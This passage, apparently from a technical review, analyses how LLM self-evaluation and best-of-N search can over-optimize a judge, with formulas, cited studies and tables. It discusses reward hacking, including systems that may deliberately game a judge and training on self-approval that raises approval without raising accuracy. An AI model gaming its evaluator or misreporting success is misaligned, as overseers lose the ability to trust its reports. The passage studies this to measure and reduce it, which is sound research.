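A small share of overrated outputs is enough to make accuracy eventually fall as the search grows. Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are correct and score 8, 79% are plainly wrong and score 5, and 1% are wrong but score 10. Best-of-N returns a correct output when the pool contains at least one correct output and no overrated ones. The chance of no overrated outputs is 0.99^N, and the chance that every output is plainly wrong is 0.79^N, so the accuracy is 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

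| N | Best-of-N accuracy | Pass@N | Average score of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 57% | 59% | 6.9 |
| 16 | 83% | 97% | 8.2 |
| 64 | 53% | nearly 100% | 8.9 |
| 128 | 28% | nearly 100% | 9.4 |
| 512 | 1% | nearly 100% | 10.0 |

Accuracy peaks at 14 samples, and beyond about 160 it is lower than for a single sample. The average score rises throughout, so someone watching only the scores would see steady progress.

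An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem, because this judge prefers the correct output in 79 of 80 random pairs of one correct and one wrong output, or 98.75%. Scoring each output many times and averaging wouldn't help either, because averaging removes random variation but not consistent overrating. The problem becomes serious when the number of samples reaches roughly one divided by the share of overrated outputs, which is 100 here.

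As N grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the highest possible score. That share is zero in the example, but it's usually somewhere in between. Take a judge that only passes or fails each answer. If a share p of the samples is correct, and the judge passes a share t of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones, the ceiling is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With t = 90% and f = 10%, the ceiling is 69% on a problem where 20% of samples are correct, and 16% on a problem where 2% are correct. Drawing more samples brings a program closer to the ceiling but does not raise it.

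Tests with a small N may not reveal such a ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false passes lower accuracy by at most N × f, compared with a judge that passes the same share of correct answers and no wrong ones. If f is 1%, the loss at N = 4 is at most 4 percentage points, so the judge looks almost free of false passes. At N = 100, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the loss.

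By the same arithmetic, approval is least trustworthy on the hardest problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates the chance that an approved answer is wrong as (1 − a)f/r, where a is the model's accuracy on the problem, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes, and r is the share of all answers that it passes. Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If it passes one answer in four, about 3% of the answers it passes are wrong. If it passes only one in 32, about 31% are. Approval after many rejections is therefore weaker evidence of success than approval on the first try.

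### How far selection can move the outputs

The usual measure of how strongly best-of-N selects is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its output distribution from the model's. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-N is to return an output than the model is to sample it, averaged over the outputs best-of-N returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The value doesn't depend on what the scores mean. Let u be an output's rank among the model's ordinary outputs, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. An output at rank u wins when the other N − 1 samples all rank below it, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

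log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives 1.2 nats at N = 8 and about 3.9 nats at N = 128. It assumes that no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is in general an upper bound. In the example with three kinds of output, where ties are common, the true value is 3.2 nats at N = 128.

The formula sets the same limit on how far selection can move the outputs whether they move toward correct answers or overrated ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if true quality is normally distributed, a divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. This limit is 2.8 standard deviations at N = 128 and 4.0 at N = 8,192. Even a perfect judge would gain little from 64 times as many samples, and an imperfect one would also be exposed to much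 rarer mistakes.

### Early measurements of over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of how this kind of selection affects true quality. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, as the true quality. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate this model, then selected outputs by the smaller judges' scores.

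For best-of-N, true quality followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the judge. Quality rises until d = α/(2β), then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. α and β changed smoothly with the judge's size, and the decline was weaker for larger judges.

They also worked out the effect of random error alone. If quality and error are independent and both normal, an output's expected quality rises with its score at a fixed rate, equal to the variance of quality divided by the total variance. When the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of expected quality. Random error of this kind therefore makes the gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, but never makes expected quality fall as the score rises. Since they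 did observe a fall, they concluded that something else was involved, most likely that strong selection finds outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, a judge may learn to favor longer answers because they are better in its training data, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Aouad and colleagues have since repeated the measurements with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and pools of up to 8,192 outputs. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the judge, from 600 to 300,000. The highest quality selection could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M. For their smallest judge, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth was clearly very slow. Their theory also implies that the largest useful N grows roughly in proportion to M. A model that judges its own answers has no equivalent of M,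 but the information it has about a problem presumably limits useful selection in a similar way.

### Why the tail of the errors matters

Normally distributed errors do less harm to selection because very large ones are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common, a very high score usually comes from one huge error. Suppose that quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and that an output scores 10. A quality above even 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million outputs, while an error above 10 occurs about once in a thousand. The output is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one with a large error.

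Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for errors that are independent of quality. When the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the average without selection as the threshold rises. When the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit.

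The bonus for the luckiest wrong answer also grows faster when the errors have a heavier tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest of n errors grows as (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. Going from 8 candidates to 128 multiplies the bonus by about 1.5 for normal errors (θ = 2), 2.3 for exponential errors (θ = 1) and 5.4 for errors with θ = ½.

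But heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality only cancel the benefit of selection. For selection to make the result worse than an unselected output, the errors must be related to quality. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, so they suspect that such a relationship caused the decline Gao and colleagues saw.

A judge's errors can depend on quality even when they average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the judge makes such errors only on mediocre outputs. Moderate selection by this judge improves quality, but under extreme selection almost all the top scores go to mediocre outputs with large upward errors, and the improvement disappears.

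Most forms of self-evaluation use a scale with a maximum, such as a probability or a mark out of 10, so their errors can't have a truly heavy tail. They can still be unsafe, as the judge with three kinds of output was, even though it never gave a mark above 10.

### Choosing pessimistically

One response to unreliable scores is to select less aggressively. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) start from the judge's mean squared error on ordinary outputs, ε². Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on the outputs it returns is at most Nε², and the typical error can be as large as ε√N. Their bound on the distance from the best achievable quality has one term that shrinks as 1/N, because larger pools contain better outputs, and another that grows as √N, because larger pools expose more of the judge's errors.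 They also construct cases in which best-of-N loses about ε√N.

Stopping at the right number of samples, N, would limit the damage, but the right N varies from prompt to prompt and is hard to know in advance. An alternative called inference-time pessimism separates the strength of selection from N. It multiplies each output's probability by a weight of (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ. The programmer sets β, and the algorithm finds the λ that makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. In practice, it goes through the samples and accepts each with a chance proportional to its weight. A high score makes an output more likely to be chosen, but by an amount that doesn't grow with N.

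In the example with three kinds of output, setting β to 0.65 gives λ = 5. The plainly wrong outputs then get no weight, and the chosen output is correct 92% of the time, however many samples the program draws. Best-of-N peaks at 83%. Choosing β well requires some idea of how unreliable the judge is. With β = 0.01, the method selects so strongly that it returns only overrated outputs, and with β = 1.65, it selects so weakly that accuracy is 48%.

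Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with pessimism on three sets of questions with four separately trained judges, drawing 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest judge, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest judge, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, but many differences were within the margin of error, and the comparison used the best β for each combination.

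In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) think this approach holds back too many good but slightly unusual answers. Their method, caution, penalizes individual outputs instead. They train a small network to predict the judge's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on, so the program subtracts a penalty from the score.

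The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per problem, with the same small judge that did worst in Huang and colleagues' tests.

| Problem set | Judge alone, peak → N = 512 | Judge with penalty, peak → N = 512 | Penalty alone, peak → N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
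| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The network was trained only on GSM8K answers. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer worked best, and adding the judge's score made the results worse. Some of the benefit of favoring typical answers may come from formatting. In one example, the judge ranked a long, wrong solution first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution had also ignored the required answer format, which typical answers follow.

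Both methods work best when overrated outputs are rare. In self-scored search they may be common, as 47 was in the counting problem. Suppose 10% of outputs are overrated instead of 1%, with 20% still correct. Best-of-N accuracy then peaks at 42% with five samples and falls below the single-sample rate of 20% by N = 16. Pessimism reaches only 55% even with the best β, because a penalty for unusual outputs would do little about a mistake that appears in 10% of answers.

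## Experiments in which the model's own scores steer the search

Buvanesh and colleagues have most directly measured how often a model makes a mistake and then approves it, as with 47 in the counting problem. They had models rank their own solutions many times, then separated intermittent ranking errors from those that kept recurring.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Take one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, and let p be the probability that the judge scores the wrong one at least as high. If each misordering counts as 1 and each correct ordering as 0, the average is p and the variance is p(1 − p). The ideal average is 0, so the squared bias is p². The two parts add up to the whole error:

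p = p² + p(1 − p).

A pair that the judge misorders 95% of the time contributes about 0.90 of squared bias and 0.05 of variance, so its error is almost entirely systematic. A pair that it misorders 5% of the time contributes 0.0025 of squared bias and 0.0475 of variance, so its error is nearly all noise. Averaging the sum of the two terms over every pair of a correct and a wrong solution gives the ranking error, which is the share of such pairs that the judge misorders.

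Repeated judging reduces the variance, but its effect on the bias depends on which solution gets the higher mark on average. Suppose marks have a standard deviation of 2 around their averages, the two averages differ by 1, and the correct solution has the higher average in 80% of pairs.

| | One mark each | Mean of 16 marks each |
|---|---|---|
| Misordering when the correct solution has the higher average | 36.2% | 7.9% |
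| Misordering when the wrong solution has the higher average | 63.8% | 92.1% |
| Ranking error over all pairs | 41.7% | 24.7% |
| Part due to squared bias | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| Part due to variance | 23.1% | 7.2% |

Averaging repeated scores nearly eliminates ranking errors when the correct solution has the higher long-run average, but makes them almost certain when the wrong solution does. With unlimited repetition, the ranking error would settle at 20%, all of it from bias.

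### Scoring solutions in random groups

In SCORPIO, Buvanesh and colleagues repeat their group scoring over several rounds and average each solution's scores. They shuffle the solutions before each round so that each one is scored alongside different solutions. With groups of four, scoring 128 solutions once takes 32 calls instead of the 128 needed to score them individually, so the same budget allows more rounds.

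They tested group scoring with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, 131 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, and 100 reasoning puzzles. Each model judged 128 of its own solutions per problem. On mathematics and puzzles, group scoring's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points above that of the best alternative. On programming, all the scoring methods ended up about equal.

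In every case, accuracy levelled off below pass@128, by an average of 14.3 points. More scoring made the rankings steadier but not much more correct. Between the 10th and 20th rounds, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias already made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted the variance after M rounds with the curve a + b/√M and, by extrapolating, estimated that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

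The fit is very close, and a square root is expected because the pairs whose order is still uncertain after M rounds are those whose average scores differ by less than roughly 1/√M, and the number of such pairs shrinks at about the same rate. This makes the extrapolation believable, but it describes misordered pairs, not the 14.3 points. Selection depends only on which solution ranks first, so a single overrated solution can be selected over a correct one while hardly changing the ranking error.

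Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, showed the same pattern. It made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then scored summaries of them in groups. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, while variance kept falling and bias stayed flat. Some of that bias may come from the summaries, which can leave out the detail that shows why an attempt failed.

The shortfall also grows with the number of candidates. When GPT-OSS-20B chose among its own programs using the pairwise tournament of Singh and colleagues, the gap to pass@N widened from about 5 points with 8 candidates to 11 with 128. On mathematics it widened from about 6 to 11. Accuracy still rose a little in both cases, but the model failed to find most of the extra correct answers. This differs from the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured, in which true quality fell.

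Group scoring relies on disagreement within a group, so its value depends on how common correct solutions are. In the competition problem whose answer is 1/576, 45 of the 128 solutions were correct and 67 gave the same wrong answer, 576. A random group containing one of those wrong solutions has about a 73% chance of also including a correct one. If only 3 of the 128 had been correct, the chance would have been 7%. A wrong solution is therefore least likely to be grouped with a correct one on the hardest problems, where selection matters most.

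### What more judging buys

Singh and colleagues had already found that models judge their own solutions better by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them one at a time. With 16 candidates per problem, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on the CodeContests programming set was 66.1% with single scores and 73.3% with paired comparisons. The gain on competition mathematics was 10 points. For each of 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches and chose one after reading only the issue and the patches, without running anything. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, choosing by single scores resolved 28.3%, and choosing by paired comparisons resolved 33.3%.

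Their examples suggest why single scores do badly. On one problem, the model gave 12 of 16 programs full marks, though only 4 were correct, and selected one that was too slow for large inputs. On another, the only correct program got 8 out of 10 while a wrong one got 10, but comparing the programs put the correct one first.

The two groups disagree about how to choose the pairs. Singh and colleagues' tournament, which pairs solutions with similar running scores, reached 76.3% on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, against 72.5% for random pairs. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairing did as well or better with the same amount of compute. Pairing solutions with similar scores made the verdicts less consistent, though on programming it also made them less biased. The difference in the first result is only five problems, and it came from pools of 16 instead of 128, so how the pairs are chosen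 probably matters less than whether solutions are compared at all.

Repeating a judgment brings smaller gains. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. It ranked the successful one higher in 74.7% of pairs after one evaluation and 77.5% after 16. Splitting the question into three criteria (whether the attempt met the specification, produced the right output and avoided errors) and averaging the results gave 78.3%. When another model judged videos of robots handling objects, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.4% with eight evaluations and then levelled off.

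In one of the paper's cases, the judge made an error that repetition can fix. An agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly, while in the failed one it tested against an altered copy of the database. With whole-number marks from 1 to 5, the judge gave the two attempts the same mark in 88 of 100 trials. With probability-weighted marks on a 20-level scale, it ranked the successful attempt higher in 77 trials and the failed one higher in 23. With p at 0.23, the squared bias is only 0.05 and the variance 0.18, so averaging a few such marks would usually rank the successful attempt higher.

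However, the gains from more comparisons soon shrink. With 20 attempts at each of 89 tasks, a random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. A tournament using 1,400 comparisons in total raised this to 64.6%, and comparing every pair, which took 13,111 comparisons, raised it to 67.4%. Most of these results come from one model judging another's work. In the paper's main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. An older and cheaper model was therefore of some use as a judge, but this isn't evidence about self-evaluation.

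Longer reasoning may change a judge's opinion, whereas repeated scoring only brings the mean score closer to the judge's average opinion. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, found that judging improved steadily as reasoning models wrote more before giving a verdict. According to the 2025 version of their paper, reasoning judges choosing among 8 answers outperformed direct-scoring judges choosing among 64 by 4.3% to 6.6% at a fixed compute budget. Having the judge compare solutions side by side, or commit to its own answer first, can also change its opinion.

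Another option is to train the model to evaluate its own work. Singh and colleagues trained one model both to write programs and to compare them, rewarding its comparisons for agreeing with hidden tests. Without safeguards, the model learned to give every program a middling score, which avoided large errors but was useless. When the training included pairs of two wrong programs, the model could also collapse into writing empty programs, because those were easy to judge correctly. They fixed these problems by rewarding only scores that were both confident and accurate, and by using only pairs with at least one correct program. With these fixes, a model trained to compare programs was 6.5 to 7.3 points better at choosing among its own than a model trained to score them one at a time.

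### Steering unfinished solutions

Judging is harder in a tree search because it requires predicting how an unfinished solution will turn out. Buvanesh and colleagues told the model how many tokens remained and asked how likely each attempt was to reach a correct answer within them. They compared group scoring with two other ways of guiding the search: DeepConf, which uses the model's token probabilities and so needs no extra calls, and ThinkPRM, a separate small model trained to check reasoning steps.

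On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that GPT-OSS-20B already handles well, token probabilities guided the search as well as group scoring did. On programming, group scoring was 10 points better than the best alternative with GPT-OSS-20B and 12 points better with Qwen3.5-4B. The trained judge ThinkPRM did poorly on programming, probably because its training data was mathematical, which gave it a narrower range than the general model judging its own work. Scoring each unfinished solution three times instead of once added 2 to 6 points. Results still fell short of pass@N, as they had with finished solutions.

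These results are better than the earlier ones from beam search guided by perplexity, where widening the search had no effect or made results worse. The programs differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a model's evaluation of a partial solution can evidently provide useful information that its raw token probabilities don't.

Training can also make a model's confidence more useful for guiding search. In *Guided by Gut*, Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to try to make a model's confidence more reliable, then ran a tree search guided only by that confidence at each step. With this method, models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters matched or beat models of 32 to 70 billion on hard mathematics. The search was about as accurate as one guided by a separate trained judge, and eight times faster. The training used only 817 worked problems and took about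 a day. But training that changes a model's confidence also changes what it writes, so the final accuracy reflects both better proposals and better judgments. Testing the old and new confidence scores on the same set of partial solutions would separate the two effects.

### When the model merges answers without scoring them

The clearest example of extra compute reducing accuracy in these experiments is aggregation, which merges earlier answers into new ones. Buvanesh and colleagues ran ten rounds of aggregation with GPT-OSS-20B on the programming problems. Increasing the pool from 8 answers to 128 used about 16 times the compute and lowered final accuracy by 6 points. The gap between final accuracy and pass@N grew from roughly 12 points to 26.

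They traced part of the process on one problem, which required a complete Python program in a single reply. Of the first 128 replies, 5.8% contained calls to an outside tool, which the test didn't support, and nearly all of these scored zero. After repeated merging, the share rose to 40%. This hardly happened with a pool of 8. One reason may be that a pool of 8 has a 62% chance of starting with no such replies, while a pool of 128 will almost always start with several.

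When the model scored the pool after each round and passed on only the better half, tool calls nearly disappeared and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%. Over the whole set, larger pools improved the scored version's results instead of worsening them. The model could reject replies with tool calls when asked to score them, yet it copied them when asked to combine answers. How well a model judges answers evidently depends on the task the search gives it. One problem can't account for the whole 6-point loss, but it shows that a search can spread a bad behavior even when no part of the system is designed to spread it.

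### How much of the bias belongs to the judge?

If a model overrates a mistake because it made the mistake itself, a different model should judge better. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3.5-4B's solutions to four other judges. GPT-OSS-20B was a much better judge of these solutions than Qwen itself.

| | Qwen3.5-4B judges itself | GPT-OSS-20B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking error, mathematics | 0.17 | 0.07 |
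| Ranking error, programming | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answer, mathematics | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy of the chosen answer, programming | 57.0% | 71.6% |

GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of a different judge from that of a better one. A larger model from the same Qwen family also reduced the bias.

Gemma-4-E4B is a fairer comparison, since its squared bias on the programming problems was about the same as Qwen's, 0.17 against 0.18. The two judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with Gemma alone right on 7.7% and Qwen alone on 6.2%. Qwen misordered 23% of pairs, so Gemma must have misordered about two-thirds of those too. Most of Qwen's errors on its own work are therefore more likely due to wrong programs that would fool many models of similar strength than to a bias toward that work. Correcting the remaining third would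 still be useful, and combining the two judges' scores might correct some of it, though nobody has reported that test here.

### Searching for the highest probability of "Yes"

In best-of-N, the judge scores only answers the model has written. *P(Yes)* (Stambler, 2026) removes that restriction. A program fills in an answer, prompts the model to judge whether the whole answer is correct, and changes the entries to raise the probability of "Yes". The model writes no solution or reasoning. This is the closest of these experiments to direct optimization against a model's judgment.

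In one puzzle, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev must fill four seats according to clues such as "Dev sits somewhere left of Ana". The starting answer, built from the model's preferences for each guest, puts Ana and Dev in seat 2, Ben in seat 1 and Cleo in seat 3. The model gives this answer a 0.14 probability of being correct. The only valid solution moves Dev to seat 1 and Ben to seat 4, and the model gives it a probability of 0.80.

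A search that changes one seat at a time can get stuck here. If only Dev moves, he collides with Ben in seat 1, and if only Ben moves, Ana and Dev still share seat 2. Stambler's program therefore also measures pairs of changes. It defines the energy of an answer as E = −log P(Yes), so lower is better, and calculates how much a joint change differs from the sum of its parts:

pair term = E(both changes) − E(start) − (cost of the first change alone) − (cost of the second change alone).

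The starting answer has an energy of 1.97 and the solution 0.22. Suppose that moving Ben alone gave a probability of 0.10 and moving Dev alone 0.12. Those moves would raise the energy by 0.34 and 0.15, so both look bad. Together they lower it by 1.74, which makes the pair term −2.23. The program uses belief propagation on such terms to estimate which full seatings are most promising, then has the model score those. The program found the solution after the model had scored 37 of the 256 possible seatings.

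On 128 puzzles, which were either seating plans or small grids in which no symbol may repeat in a row or column, this search raised the number that Qwen3.8-27B solved completely from 2 to 30 and the share of correct entries from 27.8% to 48.5%. The full search scored about 217 answers per puzzle, while a search that changed one entry at a time ran out of moves after scoring about 43 and solved 8 puzzles. Models trained specifically to choose among options also improved. One of them, StartLux Instant, went from 10 solved to 35 on a set of 47 puzzles.

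With a less thorough search that used random edits, StartLux Instant solved 18 puzzles on average instead of 10, but its share of correct entries fell from 75.7% to 65.0%. The same thing happened with all five models in that test. On the puzzles that stayed unsolved, the program was apparently finding answers with higher scores and more mistakes. This makes some sense because the model is asked whether the entire answer is right, and an answer with one error is as wrong as an answer with four. The score can therefore be a decent guide to the solution even if it tracks partial progress poorly.

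### Checking every possible answer

A search can return a wrong answer either because it missed a correct answer with a better score or because a wrong answer has the highest score. More search can fix only the first problem. On tasks with at most 2,048 possible answers, Stambler had the model score every answer to show which problem caused an error. These tasks were the puzzles and some short forms with two to four multiple-choice entries. He used the development forms while designing the method and set the held-out forms aside.

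| Tasks | 27B model, start | 27B model, highest score | 9B model, start | 9B model, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 small puzzles | 2 | 21 | 5 | 12 |
| 64 development forms | 47 | 57 | 11 | 22 |
| 68 held-out forms | 31 | 33 | 6 | 6 |

Picking the highest-scored answer never solved fewer tasks than the starting point. The 41% success rate on puzzles is better than it may sound, since the model had to score the correct answer above hundreds of others. But on the other 30 puzzles, a wrong answer scored highest, so a perfect search would return it. On the held-out forms, the partial search solved 34, one more than full maximization, so on at least one form it seems to have stopped at a correct answer when a wrong one scored higher.

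This is evidence that the judgments can remain reliable when the search always picks the highest-scoring option, though only from a short list. If each wrong answer independently had a 1 in 5,000 chance of scoring above the correct one, the correct answer would come first 95% of the time among 256 options, 66% of the time among 2,048, and almost never among 100,000. A search over all possible replies would have far more options than that, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different replies of 100 tokens.

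The options on a form are also less likely to mislead the model than free text is. A seating plan can break a clue, but it can't contain a confident false proof, flattery or a mistake buried in a long calculation. A search that edits free text to raise P(Yes) could produce any of these, and experiments on small puzzles can't show whether the model would judge such text accurately.

### When judging has to pay its way

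Yang and colleagues include the cost of judging in SELF-POT, a benchmark that counts every call against a dollar budget. It covers 350 tasks and five low-cost models. In one of its procedures, a model writes three solutions, then reads all three and picks one. It is allowed as many tokens for choosing as for writing a whole solution. Choosing can require a large allowance, since it took between about 15,000 and 62,000 tokens in preliminary runs.

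On programming problems, the model's choices at first seemed to make the results worse. The counts below are out of 500, with 100 problems for each of the five models.

| How the program chose | Correct submissions |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 419 |
| The model's choice | 376 |
| The model's choice, or the first nonempty program if it made no usable choice | 437 |
| The program that passed the most public examples | 453 |
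| A perfect judge | 457 |

In 81 cases, the procedure failed to submit a correct program that was available. The model chose a wrong program in only 17 of these. In the other 64, the procedure produced no valid choice, often because the judging stage didn't finish. A simple fallback rule recovered 61 submissions without extra computation. Reporting only the drop from 419 to 376 would have made the models look like much worse judges than they were.

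Even so, running the programs on the few sample inputs and outputs that came with each problem did better. This nearly matched a perfect judge while saving 12% to 49% of the cost. Adding the model's judgment to break ties gave 452 correct submissions, one fewer than taking the earliest of the tied programs. Self-evaluation may add little when a task supplies even a weak outside test.

Mathematics has no such test. The model's choice, with the same fallback, was right on 186 of 292 sets of solutions, and a majority vote over the same solutions was right on 182. That difference is within the margin of error, and the vote saved 12% to 21% of the cost. Each set had only three solutions, which gives a judge few chances to pick a correct answer that the vote would miss, so the result is weak evidence about larger sets.

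A better model was sometimes also cheaper. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, choosing among its own three solutions, got 52 of 60 mathematics problems right at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt at each, got 57 right at 10.3 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, DeepSeek is cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

Self-evaluation did worst when a model judged its work while still acting. On tasks involving simulated apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 when it worked straight through and 55 when it stopped to review its progress after every two turns. These were separate runs, so some results would have differed anyway, but 34 tasks went from success to failure and only 11 went the other way. The program added each review to the model's context and could not return to an earlier state. A mistaken review can therefore do more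 harm than a mistaken score in best-of-N, which leaves the other candidates intact.

### What fixed pools and answer keys leave untested

All these experiments use tasks with known answers, which are needed to calculate ranking error, pass@N or the share of correct choices. They can therefore show whether the pool lacked a correct answer, whether the judge misordered the answers, and whether the misordering persists when the judge tries again. They are less useful for explaining why a judge consistently misorders answers. It might lack the knowledge to spot an error, or it might reward plausible style. Both would produce squared bias, but they would call for different remedies.

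Pools of 128 solutions are also too small to detect very rare overrating. If one solution in 10,000 fooled the judge completely, such solutions would appear in the pools for only one or two of the 131 programming problems. The flat or slowly rising accuracy in these studies therefore doesn't rule out a fall with larger pools.

Nearly all the scoring prompts asked, in some form, whether an answer was correct. None asked the same model to pick the safest plan and then the fastest from the same pool, so these results give almost no evidence about whether a judge can be redirected to a different goal. No experiment let a program edit free text over many steps to raise the model's approval while researchers tracked the true accuracy. Stambler's search comes closest, and extending it from four seats to a written argument would be a much harder test of the judge.

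## Checks against hidden correct answers: when approval rises and accuracy does not

The experiments so far mostly tested whether a judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers can also compare how often a judge approves the answers a search selects with how often those answers are correct. If approval rises as selection gets stronger but accuracy doesn't, the search is gaining approval without solving more problems.

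These experiments need a writer that produces answers, a judge that approves or rejects them, and a hidden check of whether they are correct, such as an answer key or a set of program tests. In self-evaluation, one model is both writer and judge. A program selects the answers the judge approves, or trains the writer to produce more of them. The researchers keep the hidden check out of every prompt and reward, because otherwise the search would optimize for it too. The approval–accuracy gap is the share of answers the judge approves minus the share that are correct. If the judge approves 90 of 100 selected answers and 30 of the 100 are correct, the gap is 60 percentage points.

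When the gap between approval and accuracy grows, selection is useless if accuracy stays the same and harmful if it falls. The system may also be gaming the judge deliberately, producing an answer because it expects the judge to grade it incorrectly. Showing this requires evidence about why the system wrote the answer, in addition to the approval and accuracy measurements.

### Sixteen programs per problem

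In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran one such test without any training. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, then approved or rejected each program without running it. Best-of-N picked one approved program at random for each problem, and hidden tests checked whether it worked.

With a single program per problem, and so no selection, approval was about 47% and the true pass rate was 27%, a gap of 20 points. With 16 programs to choose from, approval rose to about 88%, and the gap grew to 58.8 points. Selection was useless here because the true pass rate rose only to 29%.

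Much of that rise would happen even if the judge had no particular weakness, because the chosen program has the judge's approval whenever at least one of the 16 does. A judge that approved 47% of programs at random would approve at least one in almost every pool, so the approval rate would approach 100% while accuracy stayed at 27%. The gain of only two points in accuracy is therefore more informative than the rise in approval.

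That gain is surprisingly small, given that the same model approved 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones in an audit of single programs. If every problem had the same 30% chance of a correct program, the ceiling formula for a pass-or-fail judge would give a maximum accuracy of 46%. The gain is probably smaller because problems differ in difficulty. A judge can approve more programs on easy problems than on hard ones and still be unable to pick the right program for a given problem, and only that ability helps best-of-N. Approve-or-reject verdicts also leave many ties, which paired comparisons would help to break. Zhou's result is therefore stronger evidence against a small model's single verdict than against self-evaluation in general.

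Zhou also had other models judge the same 1,920 programs. With 16 programs to choose from, the gap was 37.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 52.2 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −10.6 points with a strict instruction and +72.2 with a lenient one. The programs and tests were identical, so the difference between the two Llama results comes entirely from the wording of the prompt. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy until someone has checked it against correct answers for the same prompt.

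### Training on approval

Training, unlike selection, can change which answers the model writes. In Zhou's self-play experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K question and judged them. It was then trained with direct preference optimization to make the answers it had approved more likely relative to those it had rejected. On the 1,319 test questions, approval rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

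Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by turning off the model's reasoning and having it return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it works on them properly. The restrictions let a familiar task stand in for problems at the edge of a model's ability. But a model making careless mistakes on problems it can solve is an unusual case, so the 73.5-point gap is not an estimate of the gap in ordinary use.

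As a control, Zhou ran the same training with exact matches to the answer key as the reward. The gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from the training method. But accuracy rose by only 3 points in the control, so the model could learn little from such short training even with perfect feedback. Flat accuracy under the judge's reward therefore doesn't prove that the judge's verdicts contained no useful information.

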